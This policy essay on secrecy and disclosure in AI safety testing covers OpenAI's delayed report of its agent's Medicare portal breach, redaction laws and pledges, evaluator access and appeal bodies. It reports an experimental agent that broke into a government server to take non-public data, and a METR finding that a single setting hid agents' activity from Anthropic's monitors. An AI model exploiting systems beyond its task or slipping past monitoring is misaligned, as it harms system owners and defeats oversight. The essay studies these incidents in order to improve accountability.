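The fairness concern is that only large companies have read the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview. The groups that urged Trump in September to release the framework argue that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers.

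The size of this advantage depends on which models the framework covers. People familiar with the plans told Politico that the reviews would focus on top American models and exempt cheaper ones, as Semafor noted. Not knowing the rules does little harm to a small company far below the threshold, but a company approaching it can't plan for a 30-day review without knowing whether the review will apply. Officials also help decide which outside organisations get early access to a powerful model, and firms that aren't chosen can't tell what would have qualified them.

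### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental agent, a model that can browse and run commands by itself, to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and found a way to make the server run its commands. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

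OpenAI told the agency responsible, Services Australia, almost three months later. The dates are in Australian time where the records give it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 1 September | OpenAI's Sam Altman meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles |
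| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the US date of the breach. OpenAI's security team knew about the breach for at least 29 of those days. The earlier 55 days were a failure of monitoring, not of disclosure, since the company found the breach only by reviewing billions of old test and training runs.

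Officials also have reasons to control the timing of bad news. The Australian government then made the public wait another two weeks. Emails and texts that a minister released in November show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

The harm seems to have been small. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records. But for those 29 days OpenAI knew of a hole in a government server that its owner didn't know about, and any other attacker who found it could have used it. Fear of irreversible harm can't justify this delay, because OpenAI could have told Services Australia privately in August without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

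OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking is sensible, especially when a false alarm would waste a government's time, but a month of it didn't settle the details. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials. By the end of the month, according to IT-Online, OpenAI's public account listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have found new evidence since the email, or used "credentials" in two senses. Either way, Services Australia would have been better off with a rough warning in August and a correction later.

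OpenAI came to much the same view. It apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie* reports that by then the company had notified New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. That suggests the month's delay was avoidable, although the later breach was easier to handle because OpenAI had started monitoring its tests in real time.

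Whether OpenAI meant to conceal the Medicare breach is a separate question, but some of the facts look bad. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, relaying the Guardian's Australian edition, reports criticism of the company for not raising the breach when Altman met Marles, nine days before the email. The email described the matter as a "security vulnerability" in the agency's system. The six cases OpenAI published on 16 September didn't include the breach.

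Each of these has a reasonable innocent explanation. It's unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when he met Marles. Kwon testified that staff had treated it as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. This fits OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, under which security email addresses are the preferred way to report flaws in other organisations' software. The policy suits a researcher who has found a flaw in someone else's software better than a company whose own model has exploited one, but staff could easily have followed it without thinking about the difference. Tom's Hardware reports that the September framework puts cases involving third parties on a slower track, which would explain the omission.

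The best evidence against deliberate concealment is that OpenAI sent the email at all. Services Australia hadn't noticed the break-in and might never have. OpenAI wrote only after Reuters had exposed the German wiki case, so it may have acted because silence had become riskier. The timing could also reflect a slow investigation that happened to finish in September. The documents released in Canberra come from the government's files, so they can't show what OpenAI's staff were telling each other between 12 August and 10 September.

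## Limits on what may be withheld and for how long

Perhaps nobody at OpenAI decided to withhold the Medicare breach. During those 29 days, each person who knew may have assumed that someone else was handling it. American officials created many secrets almost as casually, by accepting a default classification marking or copying one from an older document. A rule about what people may withhold has little effect if nobody has to make a decision, so developers and government testers need a deadline for deciding whether to withhold a finding.

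### A named person and a written reason

The time limit could start when testers finish a test or staff record an incident. A named senior person would then have, say, 14 days to approve the finding for publication or sign a decision to withhold some of it. That person's job shouldn't depend on the model's launch. In the Medicare case, someone at OpenAI would have had to sign by 26 August, 15 days before the company's email to Services Australia. The deadline wouldn't have forced OpenAI to tell the public, but the signer would have had to explain in writing why the agency that owned the server didn't need to know.

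If the finding concerns weapons, publishing the signer's name could expose them to threats. The company can publish the signer's job title instead and keep the name in its own records.

The reason for withholding material should identify the passage, the harm and how the passage would contribute to it. "National security" is too general, because it would fit almost any report. A specific reason would be "The rubric on pages 12 to 19 lists the correct steps in order, so a reader could follow it as instructions." If the Air Force had given a reason like that for withholding the B-29 report, a judge could have checked it against the text.

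The Federation of American Scientists objected that officials can usually think of a rationale for secrecy. Having to give a specific reason won't stop a determined liar, but it does give later readers a claim that could turn out to be false. Lazy signers will copy reasons from a template, though an auditor can catch some of this by checking whether the same sentence appears on unrelated reports.

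The easiest way around both safeguards is to avoid producing a finding. A team can call a bad result preliminary, discuss it only by phone, or stop a test that is going badly. Medicine had a similar problem with drug companies leaving disappointing trials unpublished, and one remedy was to register trials before they began. AI developers could also register tests in advance, so that others can see when a result is missing. They could still try a test informally first and register it only if they liked the outcome, which is much harder to prevent.

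### Reasons that don't count

The Atomic Energy Commission kept its plutonium reports secret partly because it feared lawsuits. Section 1.7 now forbids officials to classify information for reasons like that. For an AI developer, similar reasons would include avoiding embarrassment, protecting a product launch and keeping investors calm.

Companies can also class concerns about reputation as security concerns. In their paper on outside testing, Charnock and colleagues discuss the "security risks" of giving evaluators more access. They mention, in a single sentence, both leaks that could help adversaries and reputational damage if worrying model behaviour became public. They were describing the risks companies face and did not propose secrecy to protect reputations. But a company that based its redaction policy on such a list could treat bad publicity as a security threat.

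Two state laws and one company's promise now limit redaction. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish certain safety documents. They may redact these documents where "necessary to protect" their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction".

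New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a separate list of "appropriate redactions". A developer could redact text to protect public safety "to the extent the developer can reasonably predict such risks", and to protect trade secrets, the privacy of employees and customers, and information that other laws restrict. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The redaction rule that takes effect on 1 January 2027 seems to follow California's closely.

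Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Charnock, Williams and colleagues explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that under his proposal a developer could redact "security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, or third-party confidential information" from the evaluators' reports, but could not redact findings simply because they were unfavourable.

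| Rule | Documents covered | Accepted grounds for redaction | Ban on redacting a finding because it is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety documents the developer must publish | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Not stated |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | The developer's safety and security protocol | Trade secrets, predictable risks to public safety, privacy, other laws | Not stated |
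| Amodei's proposal | Outside evaluators' reports | Security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity, third parties' confidences | Stated |

Amodei's ban adds less than it seems to, because a developer already can't lawfully redact a bad score from a required document just to avoid embarrassment, which isn't on either state's list. His ban also depends on motive, as section 1.7 does. In the Spanish translation quoted in Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic can't strike out findings *only* because they are unfavourable, so it could still strike out an unfavourable finding that is also commercially sensitive.

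"Commercially sensitive" is also broader than "trade secret". A bad safety score could be commercially sensitive just because it would put customers off, even if competitors could learn nothing useful from it. The best rule would therefore combine California's narrower commercial ground with Amodei's explicit ban.

Neither state's redaction rule applies to a result that the developer never put in the document. Amodei conceded that Anthropic's own long reports have this problem, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If someone discovers the omission, that ban might catch a developer who reports four reassuring tests and leaves out an alarming fifth.

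A developer's motives for withholding a result are hard to prove, so it would help to decide what will be published before anyone knows the result. The developer could announce which figures from a test it will publish, then publish them whether they are good or bad. It could not then withhold a poor score by claiming that scores are commercially sensitive. A cautious developer could promise to publish very little, but outsiders would at least see how little it had promised.

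For now, the ban on redacting unfavourable findings is a company's promise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

### Separating the hazardous parts

Reviewers of 25-year-old American files often withheld a whole record because of one sensitive word. AI testers can avoid this by writing two documents from the start, a public report with the conclusion and supporting figures and a restricted annex with the test materials. Separating the sensitive material later is slower, and a developer that wants to hide a report can make this nearly impossible by putting a hazardous detail on every page.

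A developer can also publish the conclusion and withhold the evidence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into this when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

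METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, and that METR's own team had some disagreements about the findings. Readers therefore know roughly what METR concluded but can't judge those disagreements for themselves.

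Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

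This is a serious argument, because a method for speeding up AI research could be dangerous if used carelessly. It is also very convenient for Anthropic, since the same redactions protect its lead over competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. The argument is stronger for withholding the methods than for withholding measurements of their effect, although a detailed enough measurement could reveal which methods work. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons, but gave no date for a decision.

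METR's notice is nevertheless a good model. In it, METR quotes Anthropic's reason, admits how much important evidence is missing, and refers readers to a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the sensitive information. An earlier METR report on several companies was less clear. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that it left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

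Anthropic also let METR publish unwelcome conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that a similar report from that February did not adequately support its own conclusion. So a broad right to redact doesn't always lead a company to withhold bad news, though in these cases the public depended on Anthropic's restraint.

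McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from Amodei's promise, so it did not test that promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that, under the terms Anthropic announced in October, METR can publish without prior approval, and redactions are limited to areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Those limits don't necessarily protect other evaluators. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes three tiers of evaluators, some of whom need Anthropic's authorisation to publish.

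A developer could also negotiate what Charnock, Williams and colleagues call an exit clause, which lets it block the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. They acknowledge that it might persuade reluctant companies to take part. But it would let a company withhold every unfavourable finding without redacting anything, which would defeat most of the other safeguards.

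### A biological test, worked through

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, tests whether its new model helps untrained people with one step of a biological attack. It recruits 60 volunteers and gives each a harmless stand-in for that step. Thirty use the model with its safeguards switched off, and 30 use ordinary internet search. Two biologists grade the answers without knowing which volunteers used the model.

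With the model, 18 of 30 volunteers succeed, or 60%. With search, 6 of 30 succeed, or 20%. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 30 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.23

The true difference is therefore probably between 17 and 63 points. Larkfield had said in advance that 20 points or more would count as substantial help. Its best estimate, 40 points, is twice that threshold, but the range extends slightly below it.

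Larkfield finishes the test on 1 March 2027, and its head of risk assessment has until 15 March to sign a decision. She decides as follows:

| Part of the finding | Decision | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Publish | 29 March 2027 |
| Scores for both groups | Publish | 29 March 2027 |
| Sample size | Publish | 29 March 2027 |
| Margin of error and any disagreement | Publish | 29 March 2027 |
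| Name of the step | Withhold | Expires 29 September 2027 |
| Prompts that drew out the best answers | Withhold | Expires 90 days after repair, or 29 March 2028 if sooner |
| Questions, rubric and the model's answers | Withhold | Expires 29 March 2029 |

The conclusion might encourage a would-be attacker to try the model, so Larkfield takes four weeks to check that the public version's safeguards block this kind of help. But hospitals, governments and companies that sell laboratory supplies need to know about the risk. Withholding the conclusion would also leave customers thinking the model had passed.

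Nobody can make a pathogen with the numbers 18, 6 and 30 or the margin of error. Without the three numbers, readers would have to trust Larkfield that the help was "substantial", and a critic couldn't point out that the test was small. One of the two biologists also thought the stand-in was easier than the real step, and Larkfield publishes her objection because it could mean that the result overstates the danger.

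The rubric is easy to justify withholding, because an attacker could follow it. The name of the step is a harder case, because suppliers and biosecurity researchers could use it to add protection at the right point, but attackers would also learn from it where the model is most useful. Larkfield can give the name privately to the people who need it and keep it out of the report for six months.

The public notice could read:

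> **Notice of removed material, biological test 7, 29 March 2027**
>
> Larkfield removed 41 of the 68 pages in this report. The remaining pages give the conclusion, every score, the number of volunteers, the margin of error and one grader's disagreement. The removed pages name the step we tested and contain the prompts, the questions, the grading rubric and the model's answers. The name could direct an attacker to the model's most useful ability, the prompts could help an attacker get similar answers, and a reader could use the rubric and answers as instructions. The removals limit how far readers can check our conclusion, because they cannot judge from the published pages how closely our stand-in resembles the real step. We removed nothing for commercial or reputational reasons. Our head of risk assessment, who has no role in launching the model, made this decision on 15 March. The restriction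 on the step's name expires on 29 September 2027. The restriction on the prompts expires 90 days after we confirm that our safeguards block them, and no later than 29 March 2028. The restriction on everything else expires on 29 March 2029. If we renew any restriction, we will publish the new reason and date. We have kept a complete copy of the report.

A company would most like to leave out the third paragraph. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators state whether redactions are material to their conclusions, and these redactions clearly are. The test number also matters, because if Larkfield numbers its tests in order and has published only tests 2, 5 and 7, anyone can ask about the other four.

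Rules about redaction can't stop Larkfield from misleading people with an accurate notice about a badly designed test. It might choose a stand-in so hard that nobody succeeds, or give the volunteers too little time, and then publish a reassuring score.

### How long to withhold

Officials will put off deciding whether to release information if the rules let them, as Ronald Reagan's 1982 order did. An expiry date forces them to justify the secrecy again or release the information.

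The ten-year limit that the Moynihan Commission proposed would often be far too long for AI findings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the leading model on its index of capabilities changed about every seven weeks (the median) from February 2024 to June 2026. At that pace, a ten-year term would cover

520 weeks ÷ 7 weeks ≈ 74 periods

The actual number of new leaders may differ from 74, because the pace could change and a few long gaps would make the average gap longer than the median. A model can also stay in use long after it loses the lead. But a warning published in 2037 can't help someone choosing a model in March 2027.

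Different parts of a finding also stop being dangerous at very different speeds. Suppose the harm from releasing something starts at H and halves every h months or years, while the benefit of releasing it stays at B. Release becomes worthwhile after

t = h × log₂(H ÷ B)

If the harm starts at 20 times the benefit, it must halve about 4.3 times (log₂ 20) before the two are equal. A prompt that gets around a safeguard might lose half its danger each month after the developer repairs the safeguard, so the developer could publish it 4.3 months after the repair. Instructions for a step in making a pathogen might lose half their danger only every ten years, as defences improve, so they should stay secret for 43 years. These numbers are invented, but they show how a single ten-year term could be nearly thirty times as long as the prompt requires and less than a quarter as long as the instructions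 require.

The difference is that a prompt usually exploits a flaw in particular models, and developers can fix that flaw. A pathogen's biology doesn't change when a company releases a new model, so good instructions would be useful to an attacker with any model or without one.

Some prompts don't fit this pattern, because they also work on other companies' models. Nobody can repair the copies of a downloadable model that people already have. It therefore makes sense to count the withholding period from the repair, as Larkfield does, and to warn other affected developers privately before publishing. The policy should also set a fixed final date for publication, because a company could otherwise keep a secret indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

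Conclusions need a different calculation because the benefit of releasing them also falls over time. Suppose again that this benefit halves every six months, while the harm from release halves every year. After two years, a quarter of the harm remains but only a sixteenth of the benefit, so release looks worse than it did at the start. A developer who finds a conclusion too dangerous to publish in the first month should therefore publish a vaguer version immediately, perhaps without naming the step or the type of attack, instead of waiting.

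A few weeks is usually enough to check a result, warn the people at risk and fix what can be fixed. A developer who needs to withhold the result for longer should have to sign a renewal. An organisation whose system is already exposed, like Services Australia, should get a private warning within days.

A developer that withheld parts of 200 findings a year and spent half a day on each renewal would need 100 working days, less than half of one person's working year. Companies may still complain about the paperwork, as the Clinton administration did about the commission's ten-year limit. The work will grow with the number of withheld findings, which gives companies a mild incentive to withhold fewer.

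The obvious way to evade expiry dates is to renew every restriction automatically. A company can make this harder by requiring a different person to sign each renewal and give a new reason, and by publishing how many restrictions it renewed and how many lapsed. If it renews all of them for three years in a row, the expiry dates are having no effect.

Automatic release is also dangerous for some material, such as the nuclear secrets that agencies released by accident in the 1990s. If Larkfield's staff miss a renewal date, the score can safely be released by default, but the rubric should stay withheld. For material like the rubric, the company should instead face a penalty that doesn't endanger the public, such as having to let an outside reviewer decide on that renewal.

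### Keeping the full copy

An expiry date on secrecy is useless if the company destroys the material first. Judith Palya Loether could read the report on her father's crash half a century later only because the Air Force had kept a copy.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to keep redacted information for five years but doesn't set a date by which the redaction must end. A developer could redact a finding and lawfully delete it five years later without the public ever seeing it. The June 2025 text of the RAISE Act required developers to keep the full protocol for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years, which would be better for a model that stays in use for a long time. But the simplest rule would be to require a company to keep the full copy until the redaction ends and for several years afterwards.

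The copy also has to include enough to check the result. For an AI test, this means the questions, the model's answers, the grading code, the safeguard settings and, ideally, the exact version of the model, since nobody can run the test again if the company deletes it. Most developers already store old models, though keeping one working for a decade would take some effort.

A company can prove that it hasn't altered the copy by publishing a cryptographic hash of it, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the contents. Larkfield could print the hash at the bottom of its notice, and anyone who received the full report in 2029 could check whether it produced the same hash.

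A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since March 2027. It doesn't prove that the file was complete or truthful then, and it can't recover a file the company has lost. Employees who expect others to read their records one day may also write less down, as officials with something to hide have always been able to. The register of planned tests helps a little, because a nearly empty file for a test with 60 volunteers would look odd.

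Keeping dangerous material has its own risks, because a thief who stole Larkfield's full copy would get the rubric, the answers and the prompts together. The company can reduce the danger by storing the copy offline and requiring two people to open it. If an answer is unusually hazardous, such as a complete working protocol that the model produced by accident, destroying the text may be better. The signed record should then include what the company destroyed, who approved it and why, so that the discovery is still documented.

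## Independent review of what is withheld

In its notice of removed material, Larkfield says what it took out, why, and for how long. But anyone who doubts the company's reasons needs someone else to read the missing pages. The American government has had a panel that does this for classified documents since 1995.

### The government's appeals panel

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) has members from the departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the national security adviser's staff. The CIA can add a voting member when the panel discusses its secrets, as ISOO explains. The panel decides by majority, so an agency that wants to keep a document secret can be outvoted. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) credits this rule with preventing a good deal of overclassification.

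If a historian wants to read the engineer's grid memo, she first asks the engineer's agency to review it for release. Under the procedures ISOO (2026) issued in August, she can go to the panel if the agency rejects her final appeal, takes more than 180 days to answer that appeal, or takes more than a year to answer her original request. The panel's staff then ask for the memo, and the agency has 60 days to send it or explain why it hasn't. If the panel votes for release, the agency's head has another 60 days to appeal to the president, according to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019).

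The panel often disagrees with agencies. The 2017 figures below come from Unredacted, the 2024 figures from ISOO, and the others from the National Archives.

| Fiscal years | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret as the agency wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| 2017 | Not given | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
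| 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

The panel sees a very unusual selection of documents, so its decisions don't show that agencies wrongly classify three quarters of their secrets. Requesters don't choose documents at random, and most requesters are experts. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) counted 1,195 pending appeals, of which three people had filed 820, or 69%. Such requesters probably know which old secrets an agency will struggle to defend. Journalists rarely use the procedure because it takes too long.

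The results also depend on whose appeals the panel reaches. From 2015 to 2019 it released at least part of 227 of the 244 documents requested by one historian, Peter Pesavento (93%), but 66 of the 95 requested by another, William Burr (69%). The panel chooses the order of its cases, and may favour first-time appellants and questions it hasn't considered before. In 2024, 18 of the 33 documents came from a single appeal about Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War.

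Not every release by the panel reverses an agency's decision. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, more than half of the pending appeals exist because an agency missed a deadline, and in many of them the agency never made a first decision for the panel to reverse. "Released in part" can also mean anything from one sentence to nearly the whole document.

The figures are still good evidence for the narrower claim that when informed people pick old documents an agency has refused or failed to release, officials from several agencies usually find that at least some of the text no longer needs protection. These officials have clearances and work mostly for departments that keep many secrets, so a general dislike of secrecy is unlikely to explain their findings.

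### Eighteen years for an answer

The panel's backlog grew from 221 appeals in 2010 to 1,286 in 2019, while its output fell from 49 appeals a year to 24. In fiscal 2024 it decided 14, closed another 44 for reasons such as withdrawal, and received 34 new ones. At that pace, the 1,200 or so appeals then pending would take

1,200 ÷ (14 + 44 − 34) = 50 years

to clear. On 31 August 2026 the panel released 38 documents in a case numbered 2008-026, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*. It can move faster when it wants to. For the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, it ruled on two related appeals numbered 2022 and 2023.

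The panel's small staff is only part of the problem. LLRX found about 400 appeals waiting for an agency to send the documents, some since 2011. The panel's good reputation may also attract appeals, because requesters expect a fairer hearing there than from the agency.

One of the two ways the August 2026 procedures try to shorten the queue is by letting the panel send a case back to an agency that never answered. The agency then gets another year for an original request or another 180 days for an appeal, plus 30 days for the paperwork. This is a long extension for an agency that has already missed the same deadline once, and the procedures set no penalty for missing it again. But a firm answer within 13 months would be much better than a 50-year wait.

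Agencies must now also update their classification guides to match the panel's rulings. According to LLRX, agencies had largely ignored earlier rulings, so historians had to win the same argument repeatedly. If agencies comply this time, one decision about an old type of radar could release hundreds of documents. This is probably the more promising change because it doesn't require the panel to hear more cases.

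### Other people who can look inside

The panel is one of several official reviewers that can examine a classified finding. They differ most in whether they can force its release.

| Reviewer | Who starts the review | Can it compel release? |
|---|---|---|
| ISCAP | A requester or a cleared employee | Yes, unless the president overrules it |
| ISOO | ISOO, sometimes after a complaint | Yes, if the agency broke the classification rules, though the agency can appeal |
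| Inspector general | The inspector general or Congress | No |
| Cleared employee | The employee | No, but the employee can take the case to ISCAP |
| Congress | A committee or a member | Yes, by passing a law, or by a vote under the chamber's own rules |
| Judge in a FOIA lawsuit | A requester | Yes, subject to appeal |

Unlike the panel, ISOO and the inspectors general can look for problems that no outsider knows about. But ISOO inspected only five agencies in fiscal 2024. An inspector general can read a department's files and embarrass it with a critical report, but the department decides whether to declassify anything.

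Cleared employees are well placed to notice incorrect classification markings. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appeals of agency decisions regarding classification challenges* lets them appeal to ISCAP if their agency rejects a challenge. The panel gives these appeals priority, but it received only one in fiscal 2024, from someone at the NSA. It upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were classified. This helps colleagues who need to share the rest, though the public gained nothing.

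Congress has more power than any of these reviewers but uses it less predictably. It can order a release by law, as it did with the Kennedy records. A 2022 law directed the director of national intelligence to "appropriately" declassify information about the September 11 attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025). The word "appropriately" gives the intelligence agencies wide discretion to withhold information.

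The House of Representatives can also vote to publish classified information over the president's objection. Its intelligence committee started this procedure in January 2018 to publish a Republican memo about FBI surveillance, and the president agreed to the release within four days. A Democratic rebuttal came out three weeks later, with redactions. Congress can act far faster than ISCAP, but a majority can choose which side's account the public reads first.

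A judge hearing a FOIA case can read the disputed records in private. Congress confirmed in 1974, over Gerald Ford's veto, that this power covers classified records, and the agency has to justify withholding them. But judges don't have to use this power, and they usually give considerable weight to an agency's sworn explanation of the danger. In the lawsuit over the government's AI framework, the 30 withheld records total 60 pages. A judge could read them in an afternoon, though the Supreme Court declined to read the B-29 report in an earlier case.

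Getting to a judge may take longer than it used to. OGIS, the federal office that mediates FOIA disputes, found in *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) that 25 large departments and agencies lost 16% of their full-time FOIA staff in a year, while their backlogs grew by 27%.

Apart from Congress, these reviewers have little authority over private companies. ISCAP and ISOO deal with classified information, and FOIA covers only agency records, so a developer's private test results need some other reviewer.

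### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with similar access to systems, staff and documents as an employee who assesses risk. In the first trial, in March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks trying to get around the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe one weakness that an outsider would have struggled to find. Changing one software setting relabelled an agent's activity, so the monitors no longer checked it. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours.

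Most outside testers see much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. At the lowest of the three access levels their paper proposes, testers can send questions to the model and receive minimal information about it. These testers can't dispute the redaction of an internal result because they probably don't know the result exists.

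Even embedded evaluators can miss a lot. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the planned two, investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out four options for what the public learns from such a visit:

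- Nothing, not even that the visit took place.
- A statement that it took place, with the developer's name, the purpose and the dates.
- A summary of the findings, the access the evaluators had, and the limitations.
- A detailed report that includes the evidence and reasoning.

The first option can still lead a developer to fix problems, but it puts no public pressure on a developer that doesn't. The second could be worse than saying nothing if customers take the visit as a sign of safety. A summary lets the public learn about a failure, but readers can't judge how strong the evidence is. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. Evaluators would control the text, and developers could redact only narrow categories of sensitive information.

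They also recommend a route for complaints. Evaluators would take their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, and then serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body. Later agreements could add a government agency, which would receive a largely unredacted report in exceptional cases. These steps would get a hidden finding to people with more authority, but none of them gives anyone outside the company the power to reverse a redaction. The passage stays hidden even if the evaluators tell readers that it matters to their conclusions.

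Nuclear inspectors are more independent of the companies they inspect than AI evaluators are. The federal regulator stations at least two inspectors at every American nuclear plant, and the plant's owner doesn't choose them. AI developers invite their evaluators and can stop inviting them, which gives evaluators a reason to be tactful. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would ban payments that depend on the findings, require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, and consider a waiting period before evaluators can take a job with a developer they assessed. These rules would help, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back still has to stay on reasonable terms with the company.

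METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and still reviewed a later one, which is encouraging on this point. But one developer's tolerance of criticism doesn't show how others would react, or how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a release.

### Auditors by law and by promise

Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks, which explain how developers will manage catastrophic risks. A developer can't legally skip the audit in a bad year, which is an advantage over voluntary visits. But the developer picks the auditor, and an audit of compliance can miss a bad decision that broke no rule. Inspectors general had the same difficulty when officials had classified documents by following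 an overcautious guide.

The White House Accord, the voluntary pact that six technology companies signed in September 2026, also relies on auditors. CNA (2026) reported that the companies met administration officials on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for checking that its models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

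These dates are close enough that outsiders will soon know whether the companies met them. The auditor's independence will be harder to judge. The reported commitments don't include publishing the auditor's findings, so a company could meet every milestone and still keep all the findings private.

The government's classified AI tests have a different weakness because, under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both helps set the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside would catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, also assess the models. These private or university-run laboratories work mainly for the government, already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on money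 from the developers whose models they would assess.

The centres depend on government money, however. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them, and the NSA sponsors one of the centres on the proposal's list. A centre that gets most of its budget from the Pentagon may be reluctant to tell the NSA that the agency is wrong. The agencies would also keep the final decision. A separate proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would set up a similar centre at the Commerce Department. That centre would depend less on the NSA, though Commerce's own testing unit stopped publishing under pressure from the White House, according to press reports.

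| Arrangement | Access to the full finding | Who chooses and pays | Power to publish disagreement | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, on the recommended terms | About the same as the developer's own risk staff | Developer chooses, no pay tied to results | Yes, apart from narrow redactions | Reports at least every three months |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Limited | OpenAI agreed to host them | Yes, but OpenAI could redact nearly all non-public information | Report about six weeks after the attack |
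| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | METR has used it | After each report |
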